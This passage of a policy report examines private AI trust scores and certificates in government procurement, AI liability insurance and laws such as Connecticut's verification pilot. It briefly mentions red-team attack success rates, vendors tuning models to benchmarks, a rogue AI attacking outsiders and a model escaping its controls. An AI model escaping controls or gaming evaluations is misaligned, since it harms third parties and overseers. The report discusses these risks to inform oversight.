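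A footnote in M-26-04 lets agencies use these disclosures to compare bids, as well as to check compliance, if the tender includes a relevant criterion. A vendor could therefore add a private trust score to its benchmark results, and an agency could award points for it under a suitably worded criterion. OMB hasn't required or recommended this.

M-26-04 will expire on 11 December 2027 unless OMB extends it. Until then, departments have to write instructions for applying it. The Energy Department's guidance, DOE (2026), applies it from planning a purchase to closing the contract. States have their own rules. California, for instance, asks bidders to complete a fact sheet about any generative AI they offer, so the state receives another document written by the vendor.

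### Hickok's criticism of self-evaluation

Merve Hickok, president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy, a research and advocacy group, argues in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps* (2026) that M-26-04 relies too much on trusting vendors. Hickok points out that it sets no minimum level of detail for the cards. xAI released its model Grok 4 without a card. A later card acknowledged political bias but gave no meaningful detail on how the company was reducing it, and the card for Grok 4.1 doesn't contain the word "bias". An agency could meet the requirement by collecting such a card and still learn very little about the model.

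Hickok also objects to vendors' benchmark scores, because the AI industry often writes the benchmarks and companies can tune their models to do well on them. M-26-04 doesn't require an independent evaluation. More than 20 purchasing professionals whom Hickok interviewed agreed that AI evaluations should be independent.

This is a fair account of M-26-04 read alone, but OMB wrote the memo to complement M-25-22, which still requires agencies to test language models. Its weakness is that the requirement applies only "to the greatest extent practicable". An agency with no testers and a deadline next month can conclude that testing isn't practicable, which leaves it with only the vendor's figures. A private score could then look like a convenient substitute for testing, but it would improve on the vendor's figures only if the rater ran its own tests and the agency could see the results.

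Existing contracts are harder to defend. Agencies have to add the new terms to them only where practicable, and at the latest before using an option to extend. Most large model developers already had federal contracts. Hickok's examples include an 18-month agreement, signed in September 2025, to supply Grok for $0.42 per agency. One morning of testing costs more than that. The testing budget should depend on the harm a wrong answer could do, because an official who sets it in proportion to the contract's value will not test such a product at all.

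### The October 2026 contract clause

A newer contract clause gives agencies more power to do their own checks. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys centrally for the federal government, drafted the clause and received more than 75 comments on it over the summer. Will (2026) reports in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that GSA then issued it as a temporary departure from its ordinary regulations, effective 19 October, with formal rulemaking to follow. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* says GSA planned to add the clause to its main long-term supplier contracts on 6 November. The clause covers language models and products built on them when they handle government data.

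The clause lets the government run automated assessments of a model for bias, truthfulness, safety, "unsolicited ideological content" and anything else it chooses. The government may also suspend use of the model at any time. The contractor has seven days to report a material change that makes the model's answers noticeably more biased, less safe or less truthful. Such a report can warn the agency that an earlier score is out of date. But the contractor decides whether a change is serious enough to report, so the agency still needs to run its own tests.

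Some critics of earlier drafts welcomed the final version because GSA had removed most references to "unbiased AI principles". Will (2026) reports in *'Hallelujah'* that agencies can still ask for documents and testing methods related to those principles. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supported testing for bias but did not know what "unsolicited ideological content" meant. Because nobody has defined that term, a rater could not show that its test measures such content.

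Published accounts of the clause describe no special role for private scores. An agency could still buy a tool such as Tumeryk's to run the automated assessments, and a private formula might then help decide whether the government suspends a contractor. To contest the result, the contractor would need to know how the tool produced it. Before signing a contract, an agency that plans to use a private tool this way should settle what evidence both sides will see.

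### When a tender can demand a label

Article 43 of Directive 2014/24/EU, the main EU law on public purchasing, allows buyers to require a particular label on five conditions. If the council were in an EU country, it would have to check whether Marlow's trust score met them.

| Condition for the label's requirements | How a proprietary trust score might fare |
|---|---|
| They concern only what the council is buying | Badly, if the score counts the developer's reputation or popularity |
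| They are objectively verifiable and don't discriminate between bidders | Badly, while the rater keeps its weights and tests secret |
| The scheme's owner set them in an open process that public bodies, consumers, manufacturers and others could join | Badly, if the rater wrote the method alone |
| Any interested party can obtain the label | Well, if the rater accepts all applicants on the same terms |
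| The company applying for the label has no decisive influence over whoever sets the requirements | Well, unless the bidder controls the rater |

A score may not count as a label, because the directive defines a label as confirmation that a product meets certain requirements. The council would have to add a pass mark and explain why it accepted 800 but not 799. AIUC-1 has a better claim to be a label, since it covers a named agent and anyone can read its requirements. It is probably weakest on the requirement for an open process, because most of its known supporters are companies, their security chiefs and professional firms.

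Even when a label meets all five conditions, the council must accept other labels with equivalent requirements. If a bidder could not get any such label in time, through no fault of its own, the council must consider other suitable proof, such as a technical file. If a label also covers matters unrelated to the contract, the council can't demand it but can copy the relevant requirements into the tender. Copying requirements is also useful outside the EU. For example, a tender can require that a chatbot never reveals a case file without a login, and let bidders prove this in any way they can.

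Dubai's government runs its own seal for AI companies. When it launched the Dubai AI Seal in 2025, it announced that government bodies would give AI contracts only to companies that hold the seal. The seal has tiers that reflect a company's AI business and its contribution to the local economy.

A government-run seal has some advantages over a private score. The government can refuse an applicant without losing a client, and bidders know whom to hold responsible for a bad decision. But a government can also use its seal to promote local industry, as Dubai openly does, and a company's contribution to the economy does not show whether its chatbot gives correct answers. Article 43 would not allow an EU council to require a seal awarded on that basis, because local economic value is not a feature of the product and favours some bidders over others. A buyer elsewhere who sees Dubai's seal in a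 bid should treat it as information about the company rather than its product.

### An award decided by two points

Suppose the council gives up to 90 points for price and quality and up to 10 for trust. Bidder A gets 78 points for price and quality, and Marlow, bidder B, gets 76. Their trust scores add 5 and 9 points, so Marlow wins by 85 to 83. If Marlow's trust points are too high by two, the bidders should have tied, and if by three, bidder A should have won.

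How likely an error of that size is depends on how the council converts a score out of 1,000 into points out of 10. If it divides by 100, bidder A scored 500 and Marlow 900. Producing the tie would then take an error of 200 on the rater's scale, which is more than a competent test should be out by chance.

But many tenders use bands. For example, a score from 700 to 799 might earn 5 points and one from 800 to 899 might earn 9. Bidder A could then have scored 795 and Marlow 810. If a repeat test gave Marlow 799, it would earn four fewer points and lose the contract by 83 to 81. Its score would have dropped by only 11, and two runs of a 200-prompt test can easily differ by more than that.

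The council can estimate the risk if the rater supplies a margin of error. Suppose the errors in the two bidders' trust points are independent and follow a bell curve with the same standard deviation. Suppose also that the council has no other reason to expect either product to be better. Marlow leads by 4 measured points on trust, and Marlow deserves to win only if its true lead is more than 2.

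| Standard deviation of each bidder's trust points | Chance that Marlow should not have won |
|---|---|
| 1 | 8% |
| 2 | 24% |
| 3 | 32% |

These figures cover only random error. They assume that the score measures something the council cares about, and that Marlow didn't buy several ratings and submit the best.

How the council uses the score matters as much as the rater's accuracy, because either company could win with the same two test results. If trust counted for half as much, the bidders would get 2.5 and 4.5 points for it and tie at 80.5. If the council used the score only as an entry condition, with a pass mark of 700, both would qualify and bidder A would win by 78 to 76. With a pass mark of 800, bidder A could not compete.

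A losing bidder will notice this, so the council should choose its rule before it sees any scores. The tender has to state the rule, because the council can't fairly add it after opening the bids. One sensible rule is to recalculate the result with each trust score moved up and down by its margin of error. If the winner changes, both bidders get the same trust points and the rest of the evaluation decides, so in this case bidder A wins.

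### Four choices for a buyer

Ignoring private scores takes the least time and money, because staff don't have to study anyone's method and bidders don't have to pay for a rating. But the council might miss a real warning, such as a rater's transcript in which Marlow's chatbot reveals a resident's address. Ignoring scores is reasonable for a low-risk product or when the rater won't explain its work, as long as the council has some evidence besides the bidders' sales material.

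Accepting a score as one piece of evidence takes a few hours of staff time per bid. The council asks for the results behind the total, reads the worst failures and uses them to decide what to test or ask about. It gives no points for the number itself. A busy panel may remember the 810 and forget the qualifications, so it may help to have one person review the rater's report and pass on only the findings. For most purchases this is the best use of the private scores now on sale, because no published evidence shows that any of them predicts incidents.

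Requiring a rating or an equivalent shifts the cost to bidders, who will try to recover it in their prices. Small companies may drop out, and a tender may close before a bidder can get certified. Accepting equivalents protects competition, but staff must then decide what is equivalent, which is close to impossible for two total scores that combine different tests. Equivalence is easier to judge for a certificate with published requirements. The council can name the few requirements it needs and accept any credible proof that a bidder meets them. It should require the whole certificate only if it is willing to defend the exclusion to every company that has a good product but no certificate.

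If the contract fines Marlow when its score falls below 750, Marlow could have to pay just because the rater changed the weights. When the score falls after the award, the council should run a new test, and it should base penalties on things it can check for itself, such as wrong benefit rates or a leaked file.

Running its own tests gives the council the most relevant evidence but takes the most work. Suppose a benefits adviser needs ten minutes to write each of 300 realistic questions and three minutes to mark each answer. Writing takes 50 hours and marking takes 15 hours per chatbot, so testing two finalists takes 80 hours. If a chatbot is wrong 10 per cent of the time, the measured rate will usually be within about 3.5 percentage points of that. The council could therefore detect a large difference between the finalists but not a small one. The test would also be a poor guide to rare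 disasters or skilled attackers, for which the council may need to hire a specialist. The council would be responsible if the test were badly designed.

Public buyers can share a private test. Councils don't compete with one another, and a test that ten of them reuse costs each a tenth as much. They would have to keep the questions from vendors and replace some of them regularly. In a similar effort in the US, GSA has a partnership with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the federal standards agency NIST, that aims to help agencies avoid duplicating evaluations. *National AI Center to Connect AI Firms With Federal Buyers* (Smith, 2026) reports that a new centre at the Commerce Department also plans to work with GSA on evaluating AI for government use. Even with a shared test, each buyer would still need a short trial of the finished product, using the buyer's own documents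 and permissions, before signing.

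## Using a private score to insure AI systems

Suppose Marlow applies for liability insurance to cover lawsuits over its chatbot's mistakes, and attaches its trust score of 810 and its certificate to the application. The insurer has a strong reason to find out how reliable the score is, because if it misjudges the chatbot, it has to pay the resulting claims.

### What an underwriter needs to know

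An underwriter decides whether an insurer should accept a risk and at what price. To do this, the underwriter needs to know how often losses will occur, how large they will be and how many customers will suffer them at the same time. For house fires, underwriters can estimate all three from decades of claims.

AI has no comparable record. In mid-2025 the association of insurers at Lloyd's of London surveyed 144 people in its market and said most answers were based on opinion rather than data. The survey appears in *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, a 2026 analysis by the Washington think tank CSIS. The nonprofit Fathom, which promotes licensed private verifiers for AI, paid for the analysis.

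A test result can replace only part of the missing history. The expected cost of leaked case files, for example, is

attempts per year × share of attempts that succeed × average cost of a leak.

If the rater finds that 2 per cent of attempts to cause a leak succeed, and each leak costs $5,000, then 100 attempts a year would cost $10,000 and 1,000 would cost $100,000. The underwriter still has to guess how many attempts there will be, because the test measures only how often they succeed.

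AIUC's founders think insurers can estimate much of an AI system's risk from test results. Co-founder Rajiv Dattani told The Cognitive Revolution that insurers already know how to estimate the cost of a data leak or a lawsuit, so they can combine those costs with the failure rates from simulated attacks. AIUC's chief executive, Rune Kvist, said that some kinds of attack succeed up to 25 per cent of the time in the first round, and that fixes often cut the rate by 90 per cent. An insurer should ask whether the later rounds used new attacks, because a vendor can block the ones it has already seen and still be vulnerable to others. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes pricing the risk from traces, which are records of what an agent did during its tasks. Traces from real use would also show how often people attack the agent.

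The size of a loss is harder to estimate. CSIS lists costs ranging from C$812 for Air Canada, whose chatbot misled a passenger, to $1.5 billion for Anthropic. It attributes this range to one kind of failure, AI that confidently produces false content, but the losses had different causes. Anthropic's payment settled a copyright dispute over pirated books, and the engineering firm Arup, also on the list, lost $25 million to criminals who used fake video of its executives. An underwriter who separated these kinds of loss would have a narrower range for each, but even fewer cases to base an estimate on.

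Losses that happen together are the most dangerous for an insurer. An insurer with 1,000 customers, each with a 1 per cent chance per year of a $1 million loss, expects to pay $10 million a year. If the losses are independent, it will have more than 20 claims in fewer than one year in 500. But if all the customers run the same model and fail together, it will pay nothing in most years and $1 billion about once a century. There is then an 82 per cent chance that the first 20 years will pass without a claim, and the insurer could easily conclude that its customers' certificates were working.

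The insurer can't learn this from Marlow's score, because the rater examined only one product. It has to ask every customer which model it uses. CSIS considers the lack of such information the most basic obstacle to insuring AI. Insurers usually can't see which models their customers run, what they use them for or whether the promised safeguards exist. An outside assessor can find these things out, and the findings may be more useful to an underwriter than the total score.

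An underwriter can give a test limited weight until there is enough claims data to judge how well it predicts losses. If similar vendors cost an insurer an average of $50,000 a year, and the estimate from Marlow's test score is $20,000, giving the test a 10 per cent weight produces a combined estimate of $47,000. The insurer can raise the weight if high-scoring customers turn out to make fewer claims.

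### AI exclusions in standard policies

Many businesses have relied on "silent" cover, meaning that their ordinary policies neither mention AI nor exclude it. In *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*, Rosanes reports AIUC's estimate that more than 90 per cent of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be in such policies. Some people in the industry think AIUC overstates the problem, and point out that it would profit from more demand for specialist cover.

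Insurers have begun to close the gap by excluding AI. Since January 2026, American insurers have been able to use a standard form to exclude injury, property damage and advertising claims caused by generative AI from general liability policies. The form comes from the Insurance Services Office, which is unrelated to the ISO that publishes ISO/IEC 42001. CSIS says more than 60 insurance groups have applied to use AI exclusions, and cites a report by The Information that state regulators had approved over 80 per cent of requests.

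The insurer W. R. Berkley has proposed wording that excludes any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. A business could therefore lose cover for a claim because the claimant's lawyer mentioned AI, even if AI had nothing to do with the harm. A policy with that exclusion would be nearly worthless to Marlow, whose only product is a chatbot.

S&P Global also names AIG and Great American among the insurers that have applied. Ropes & Gray's *Old Policies for New Technology* explains that approval gives an insurer the option to add the exclusion at a later renewal, perhaps at short notice, so an application doesn't mean that customers have lost cover. AIG says it has no current plans to use its exclusion. CSIS quotes two insurance law scholars, Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey, who expect worries about AI cover to prove "either exaggerated or unwarranted", since existing policies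 already pay some AI claims.

The law firm Fenwick warns that insurers can also reduce cover by narrowing a policy's definitions, without adding a clause labelled "AI exclusion". A council that requires Marlow to carry insurance should therefore read the policy itself. Ropes & Gray says that some insurers now make customers disclose how they use and govern AI, and that how well they govern it can affect whether the policy pays. If Marlow describes a certificate of its management system as proof that the chatbot is safe, its insurer may have grounds to dispute a claim.

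### Three policies that depend on tests

A few specialist policies explicitly cover AI failures. In February 2026, ElevenLabs announced the first policy based on AIUC-1. Armilla AI and the reinsurer Munich Re sell cover that also depends on assessing the AI system.

| | ElevenLabs' policy | Armilla AI | Munich Re's aiSure |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the assessment covers | ElevenLabs' voice agents, in 5,835 tests | The customer's AI system and the evidence about its performance | The accuracy or error rate of one AI system in a particular use |
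| What the policy covers | Financial loss from false statements by the AI, and data leaks | Underperformance, false or inaccurate output, and breaches of regulations | Performance below a level agreed in advance |
| Who carries the loss | Insurers that ElevenLabs doesn't name | Insurers at Lloyd's, including Chaucer and Axis Capital | Munich Re |

The details of ElevenLabs' cover come from TBPN Digest's *AIUC launches the world's first AI insurance policy with ElevenLabs* (2026), which summarises an interview with Kvist. ElevenLabs' announcement doesn't give the policy's limit or wording, or the number of tests the company's agents failed. According to CSIS, AIUC's policies cover up to $50 million per customer.

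The tests fell into 14 risk categories, or about 417 tests per category if AIUC divided them equally. Even if the agents passed every test in a category, the true failure rate for that kind of attack could be as high as about 0.7 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. ElevenLabs says businesses run more than three million agents on its platform, and each may have its own instructions and tools. It also says agents built there are "up to 75% of the way" to their own certificate, so a customer still has work to do. A customer should ask whether the policy covers an agent before that work is finished.

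Armilla is a managing general agent, a firm that arranges and sells policies for insurers who carry the risk. Lloyd's describes it in *Armilla AI* as the first such firm to deal only in AI liability. It offers up to $25 million of cover per customer, according to CSIS. Armilla AI's *The Next Guardrail for AI Is the Insurance Market* argues that insurers base underwriting on evidence rather than intention, which is a good reason for an applicant to send full test results instead of a score.

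Munich Re's policy, on sale since 2018, has the clearest trigger. Marlow and the insurer might agree that the policy would pay if more than 5 per cent of a monthly sample of answers gave a wrong benefit rate. They would also need to agree on who draws the sample and who marks it. A trust score would make a poor trigger, since a change in the rater's weights could set it off. Cover for average performance leaves out rare disasters, such as a chatbot that keeps its error rate at 2 per cent all year but leaks a thousand case files in one afternoon.

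Marlow may not qualify for other specialist policies. One from the insurer AXA XL covers companies that develop or deploy their own generative models, but not those that use another company's model as a service. Marlow rents its model, so this policy would probably exclude it. CSIS suggests that insurers find companies that rent models harder to assess, because those companies can't inspect the model either.

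### Whether insurance keeps a certifier honest

AIUC answers critics of paid certification by arguing that a certifier that also insures its clients will lose money when it certifies badly. Kvist and Dattani draw the idea from the history of insurance. In 1752 Benjamin Franklin helped found a fire insurance company in Philadelphia. Because the company had to pay when houses burned, it set rules for safer buildings and inspected them. Later insurers backed car crash tests and Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical products.

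On this account, credit raters failed because they risked only their reputations, whereas an insurer loses money if its requirements are too lax or too onerous. Vendors also have a reason to meet the requirements. In *Who covers the damage when an AI agent goes rogue?*, Kvist told Goldman (2025) that systems that pass AIUC's audit could get better insurance terms, much as drivers do for cars with airbags.

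Fire insurers paid for Underwriters Laboratories' early work, and car insurers fund the crash tests, but at AIUC the vendor pays for its own certificate.

AIUC's insurance partners seem to carry the claims, but AIUC's own share of a loss is unclear. Dattani said AIUC would operate as a managing general agent, with established insurers carrying the risk. Those insurers would pay AIUC a commission based on the policies' profit, so after large losses it would receive much less, or nothing. Kvist added that the insurers would also stop working with AIUC, which would put it out of business. Neither gave a percentage for AIUC's share, and AIUC doesn't appear to have published one. Coverager's *Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company raises $15 million* quotes AIUC calling its partners "the world's most trusted insurers", but doesn't name them.

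In a hypothetical case, a certifier earns $80,000 by admitting a weak client that adds $200,000 a year to its insurance partners' expected losses. If the certifier bears 10 per cent of those added losses, it pays $20,000 and gains $60,000. It breaks even at 40 per cent, when it pays $80,000. Below that share, the certifier profits from admitting the client while others bear most of the added losses.

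Even bearing a large share of losses may not be enough if the certifier can lose only its commission. For example, suppose the certifier bears half of any loss, up to its annual commission of $500,000. The expected loss is $200,000 in each row below.

| How the weak client's losses occur | Average cost to the certifier | Certifier's gain from admitting the client |
|---|---|---|
| Twenty losses of $10,000 every year | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
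| A 20% chance of losing $1 million | $100,000 | −$20,000 |
| A 2% chance of losing $10 million | $10,000 | $70,000 |
| A 0.4% chance of losing $50 million | $2,000 | $78,000 |

This certifier would refuse a client that causes frequent small losses but accept one that might cause a disaster. The threat of losing its partners makes it more cautious. In the third row, it would refuse the client if the disaster cost it more than $4 million in commission and future business combined. A young certifier with few clients may not have that much to lose. A certifier with a valuable business has more reason to be careful, as White said of the credit raters before 2008.

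AIUC's partners have more money at stake, and they can demand the test results, refuse a client or stop accepting the certificate. Their judgment could be more informative to the council than the certificate. If an insurer charges certified vendors 30 per cent less than similar vendors without a certificate, it is risking its own money on the certificate indicating lower risk. The council can ask Marlow for both quotes, with and without the certificate.

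Two limits remain even if the partners do their job well. First, an insurer can reasonably accept a dangerous client at a higher premium, but the council would see only the certificate, not the premium. Second, a vendor can buy the certificate without the insurance. Dattani expects nearly every valuable AI product to need outside testing but only some to need insurance. If a certified vendor has no policy, the certifier and its partners face no insurance claims when its product fails.

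### What happened in cyber insurance

Insurers have used private scores in cyber insurance for years. Firms such as Bitsight and SecurityScorecard sell security ratings based on what anyone can detect from the internet, such as out-of-date software on a company's servers. In 2022 Bitsight and Marsh McLennan, a broker that arranges cyber insurance, reported that companies with lower Bitsight ratings had more security incidents. Both firms had a commercial interest in that result.

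Perhaps companies that neglect a public server also neglect their backups. AI raters may find it harder to establish a similar link from outside, because an internet scan doesn't show what an AI agent may do with customers' files.

Insurance can price a risk accurately without reducing it. CSIS describes a 2025 study by Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff, who concluded that cyber insurance had largely failed to improve security. Insurers competed on price and breadth of cover, so they kept their security requirements shallow and enforced them inconsistently. They also reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped finance the criminals.

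CSIS accepts these findings, which undermines its earlier claims that insurance was the only regulator to keep pace with cyber threats and that insurers' requirements determined companies' security in practice. It explains the failure more convincingly, saying that insurers never obtained tools to inspect customers' security, never pooled their incident records and never agreed on standards that an auditor could check. An AI insurer that sets premiums using an unexplained score would repeat at least the first of these mistakes.

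As a first remedy, CSIS proposes an incident database at NIST, the US standards agency. Companies would report ordinary failures voluntarily and anonymously, as pilots report near misses, while a law would require reports of severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure. Schwarcz and Wolff also want regulators to require standard reports.

Such a database could help to test AI scores if it recorded which product failed and what score it had at the time. Removing the companies' names could make it impossible to match failures to scores, so somebody would have to keep a confidential record that links them. Insurers also couldn't use voluntary reports to work out how often failures occur, because many failures would go unreported.

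### Requiring developers to carry insurance

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, would go further and have insurers judge the largest AI developers. He argues in AI Frontiers that developers should not choose the auditors who certify them, and that the law should instead require developers to carry liability insurance.

The government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers could pay. The insurers would judge the AI, either with their own specialists or by hiring independent evaluators. An evaluator would work for a company that loses money if the evaluation is wrong. Policies would last a year and cover the developer's whole business. A major change, such as training a much more capable model, would trigger a new assessment.

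Weil argues for compulsory insurance partly because AI can harm people who aren't the developer's customers. A manufacturer can safely pay Underwriters Laboratories to test a toaster, because a faulty toaster would hurt the people who buy it. A rogue AI model might attack a company that has never dealt with its developer, so pressure from customers won't prevent the attack. Compulsory insurance would also make legal liability matter more, because an uninsured developer has no extra reason to take care over the part of a judgment that exceeds its assets.

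Weil answers the objection that nobody knows how to price such policies by pointing out that insurers covered satellites and nuclear reactors before either had a history of losses. In Weil's view, insurers need only a price at which they are willing to take on the risk, and they can charge more when a developer's systems are hard to evaluate. Developers could then lower their premiums by being more open. But competition led cyber insurers to ask for too little, even though their own money was at stake. Weil acknowledges that bearing risk is necessary for good verification but not sufficient.

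CSIS defends licensed verifiers and says that insurers could use the verifiers' reports while keeping their own money at risk. Licensed verification and insurance are compatible if the insurer chooses the verifier, but if the developer chooses, the insurer has to decide how much to trust a report that its customer paid for.

Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, examines when insurance makes people more careful despite moral hazard, the temptation to take less care because somebody else will pay. Insurers can counter this by inspecting policyholders, charging risky ones more and leaving policyholders to pay part of each loss. Trout works for AIUC, though other organisations funded the research. Trout finds much less potential for insurance to reduce small losses and accidents that harm a product's own customers, because market pressure already discourages those. AIUC's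 policies for chatbots that misquote a refund rule fall largely into this category, so the findings only modestly support AIUC's main argument.

Trout sees the most potential for insurance in covering catastrophes that harm outsiders, and recommends a narrow requirement for the leading developers to buy this cover. It would come from a specialised insurer, ideally a mutual owned by the developers. Each developer would then help pay for the others' accidents, and so would want them to be careful. But the developers would also own the insurer that assesses them, so somebody else would need to check its assessments.

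Trout would also bar developers from meeting the requirement through a pure captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent company. Without that bar, a developer could comply by insuring itself, and no outsider would have money at risk on its safety. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered captives.

### Losses too large to insure and harms nobody claims for

Some losses would exceed any insurer's capital. CSIS cites a report that OpenAI had up to $300 million of cover for emerging AI risks. *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, a report by AIUC and its co-authors, describes a scenario, not a forecast, in which a severe AI event causes direct losses of about $100 billion, more than 300 times OpenAI's reported cover. The report argues that cover in the billions is achievable by 2030 if the industry cooperates, and that larger catastrophes may need government support.

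An insurer ignores the part of a loss that it could never pay. Suppose a disaster has a 0.1 per cent chance each year and would cost $1 trillion. The expected harm is $1 billion a year. An insurer with $10 billion can lose no more than that, so its expected loss is at most $10 million a year, and its premium reflects only about 1 per cent of the expected harm. Weil concedes this and says an insurer has no more at stake in such a disaster than a paid auditor does.

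Weil would therefore make insurers publish their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones and keep public oversight of the most extreme risks. Developers could also share the cost of a catastrophe that any one of them caused. CSIS favours layers of cover modelled on American nuclear insurance, in which each company insures itself up to a certain amount, the industry jointly funds the next layer and the government covers losses beyond that. CSIS puts government money last because developers could become less careful if it replaced their own.

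Weil adds that precautions against insurable losses, such as containing models during tests and monitoring agents, also reduce the risk of a catastrophe. That is plausible for a model that escapes its controls, because small escapes would produce claims first, but less so for a model that helps somebody make a biological weapon, because that model may cause no insured loss before the attack.

Some harms, at the other extreme, are too small to reach an insurer. If Marlow's chatbot costs 1,000 residents $400 each, the total harm is $400,000, but few of them would hire a lawyer over $400. Dattani says businesses often write off small AI losses too, and insurers never hear of them. A chatbot that costs many people a little money each can therefore have a better claims record than one that makes a single expensive mistake.

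Contracts can leave the developer's insurer covering only a small part of a large loss. CSIS reports that OpenAI's standard terms limit what OpenAI owes a business customer to the fees paid over the previous 12 months, except for some intellectual property claims. If Marlow's developer has similar terms, and a fault in the model costs Marlow $2 million, Marlow may recover only the $50,000 it paid in fees. The developer's insurer then has little reason to make the developer fix the fault, and Marlow's insurer can't inspect the model. A council can partly make up for this by recording wrong answers and complaints itself, and by requiring Marlow to give that record to its insurer at each policy renewal.

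## Giving a private certificate force in law

An insurer that finds a certificate useless can stop accepting it at the next renewal, but a legislature that has given the certificate a role in law has to pass another law to remove it. Until then, the certifier's mistakes may harm people who had no say in choosing it.

### Four kinds of legal effect

The weakest laws let a court consider a developer's certificate as evidence and decide how much weight to give it. Stronger laws require the court to presume that the developer took proper care unless someone proves otherwise. A liability shield goes further and either defeats the claim or limits the damages. A duty to be audited is the strongest because it also binds companies that would not choose an audit.

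| Legal effect | Example | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Evidence in court | Connecticut's pilot for independent verification organizations (IVOs) | Enacted, begins in October 2027 |
| Presumption of proper care | Colorado's AI Act of 2024 | Since revised |
| Shield from liability | California's SB 813 | Failed |
| Duty to be audited | Illinois's law on the largest AI developers | Enacted, audits begin in 2028 |

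Under Colorado's 2024 act, the presumption depended on meeting the act's own requirements, not on holding a private certificate. A company could also defend itself by fixing a violation it had found, if it followed a recognised framework such as ISO/IEC 42001. The act has since been revised, so a vendor who cites the 2024 version is citing old law. *SB 5 in Five*, from the think tank Future of Privacy Forum, compares the revised act to a law built on disclosure and notices.

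California's SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI models, and would have given developers of certified models protection in lawsuits over injury and property damage. Similar protections exist in computer security. Since 2018, a business in Ohio has been able to defeat some lawsuits over data breaches by showing that its security programme reasonably followed a recognised framework.

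The stronger a certificate's legal effect, the better the certificate has to be. Suppose a model has a 1 per cent chance each year of causing $50 million of injuries, which is an expected harm of $500,000 a year. If the developer would lose 60 per cent of the resulting lawsuits, it expects to pay $300,000 of that, and the injured people bear the other $200,000. The chances of losing in this table are invented.

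| Effect of the certificate | Chance that the developer loses | Developer's expected saving | Fall in risk needed to keep victims' losses at $200,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence | 50% | $50,000 | 20% |
| Presumption | 35% | $125,000 | 38% |
| Complete shield | 0% | $300,000 | 60% |

If the certificate costs $100,000 a year, this developer won't buy one that only serves as evidence, but it will buy one that provides a presumption or a shield. A legislator who wants developers to sign up therefore has a reason to offer the stronger protection. But a complete shield leaves victims worse off unless certification cuts the risk by more than half, and no AI rater has published evidence of an effect that large.

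### Connecticut's two acts

The Connecticut General Assembly enacted its pilot twice in 2026. The first version, in section 33 of *An Act Concerning Online Safety* (SB 5), would have run from July 2027 to June 2030. *An Act Concerning Consumer Protection, Cannabis, Data Privacy, Fire Inspections, Criminal Mischief* (HB 5222) repealed it and set up a revised pilot in section 47. The new pilot takes effect on 1 October 2027 and ends on 31 March 2031.

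The governor signed HB 5222 on 2 June 2026, according to the Connecticut General Assembly's *List of Bills Passed as of June 6* (2026). The July 2027 starting date is from the repealed version.

The revised pilot is still limited to five IVOs and voluntary for developers. The state's Department of Consumer Protection must run it "within available appropriations", and section 47 provides no new money.

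A body that wants to become an IVO has to list the harms it will check for. For each risk, it proposes:

- a definition of the acceptable level of risk
- measurements that can show whether that level produces good outcomes
- a target for each measurement, with the source of the data behind it
- a procedure for checking that verified models continue to meet the targets

An applicant might propose, for example, that no more than one in 10,000 attempts to extract another person's records should succeed. Such a limit is much more specific than a trust score, and outsiders could check the result if the IVO published its data.

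The nonprofit Fathom, which campaigned for the pilot, describes a system in which the state sets safety goals and private experts decide how to test for them. Section 47 names the broad harms to prevent, such as injury and loss of privacy, but leaves applicants to propose what counts as safe enough. The department can reject a lax proposal, but it needs staff with the expertise to recognise one.

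The repealed version gave the department more control by requiring a written agreement with each IVO that defined the scope of its programme and set minimum standards for its audits. HB 5222 dropped the agreement and requires each IVO to set those standards itself.

Section 47 doesn't require the five IVOs to use the same targets. A developer that fails one IVO's tests could try another with a looser definition of acceptable risk, which is a form of rating shopping. Developers must take part "in a manner that is transparent to the public", but the act doesn't specify whether they have to reveal a failed attempt. The department could settle this by requiring every IVO to publish its refusals.

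IVOs also need a procedure for reassessing a model after a material change to its training data, its intended use or the setting in which people use it. An IVO could then catch a certificate that no longer describes the product, provided it learns of the change. The developer of Marlow's rented model, for instance, might not know that Marlow had connected it to residents' case files.

The department must evaluate the pilot by 31 December 2028, with help from a policy institute at the University of Connecticut. HB 5222 delayed the start by three months but kept that deadline, which leaves at most 15 months between the two. The evaluators will have results from only part of that period, because the department must first approve the IVOs and the IVOs must then verify some models.

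If the IVOs verify 30 models in that time, and each has a 2 per cent chance of causing serious harm before the evaluation, there is about a 55 per cent chance that none will. In that case, the evaluators could report how many companies took part and how much it cost them, but they couldn't tell whether verification had made anyone safer.

### What a verified developer gains in court

HB 5222 keeps the earlier act's limits on using a verification as evidence, and they rule out more cases than a developer might expect.

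| Situation | Can the developer use its verification? |
|---|---|
| A tenant sues over an injury from a risk the IVO checked | Yes |
| A tenant sues over an injury from a risk the IVO did not check | No |
| A resident sues only because a chatbot revealed private records | Probably not, since this is neither an injury nor property damage in the ordinary sense |
| The attorney general or a state agency takes action against the developer | No |

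The third row is odd because preventing harm to data privacy is one of the pilot's stated purposes. A developer could pay an IVO to verify that it protects residents' records and still get no help in court from that verification if the records leaked.

A developer also loses the benefit if it acted recklessly, gave the IVO materially false information or failed to make a correction the IVO required. Recklessness may be the main dispute in the case, so a judge might have to form a view on it before the jury can hear about the verification.

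The Connecticut act bans the evidence from state enforcement actions and adds, in a clause that is easy to misread, that the evidence shall not create "any presumption, inference or defense in any such action". In an analysis of SB 5, which has the same wording, the legislature's research office, OLR (2026), takes "such action" to mean the state's enforcement actions. This is the more natural reading, though it doesn't bind a court.

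On that reading, the clause doesn't stop a jury in a private lawsuit from inferring that a verified developer was careful. The act doesn't require the jury to presume it, either. Connecticut does not give verified developers a "safe harbor". OLR records that the Senate removed a separate "safe harbor program" from SB 5 in the same amendment that added the IVO pilot.

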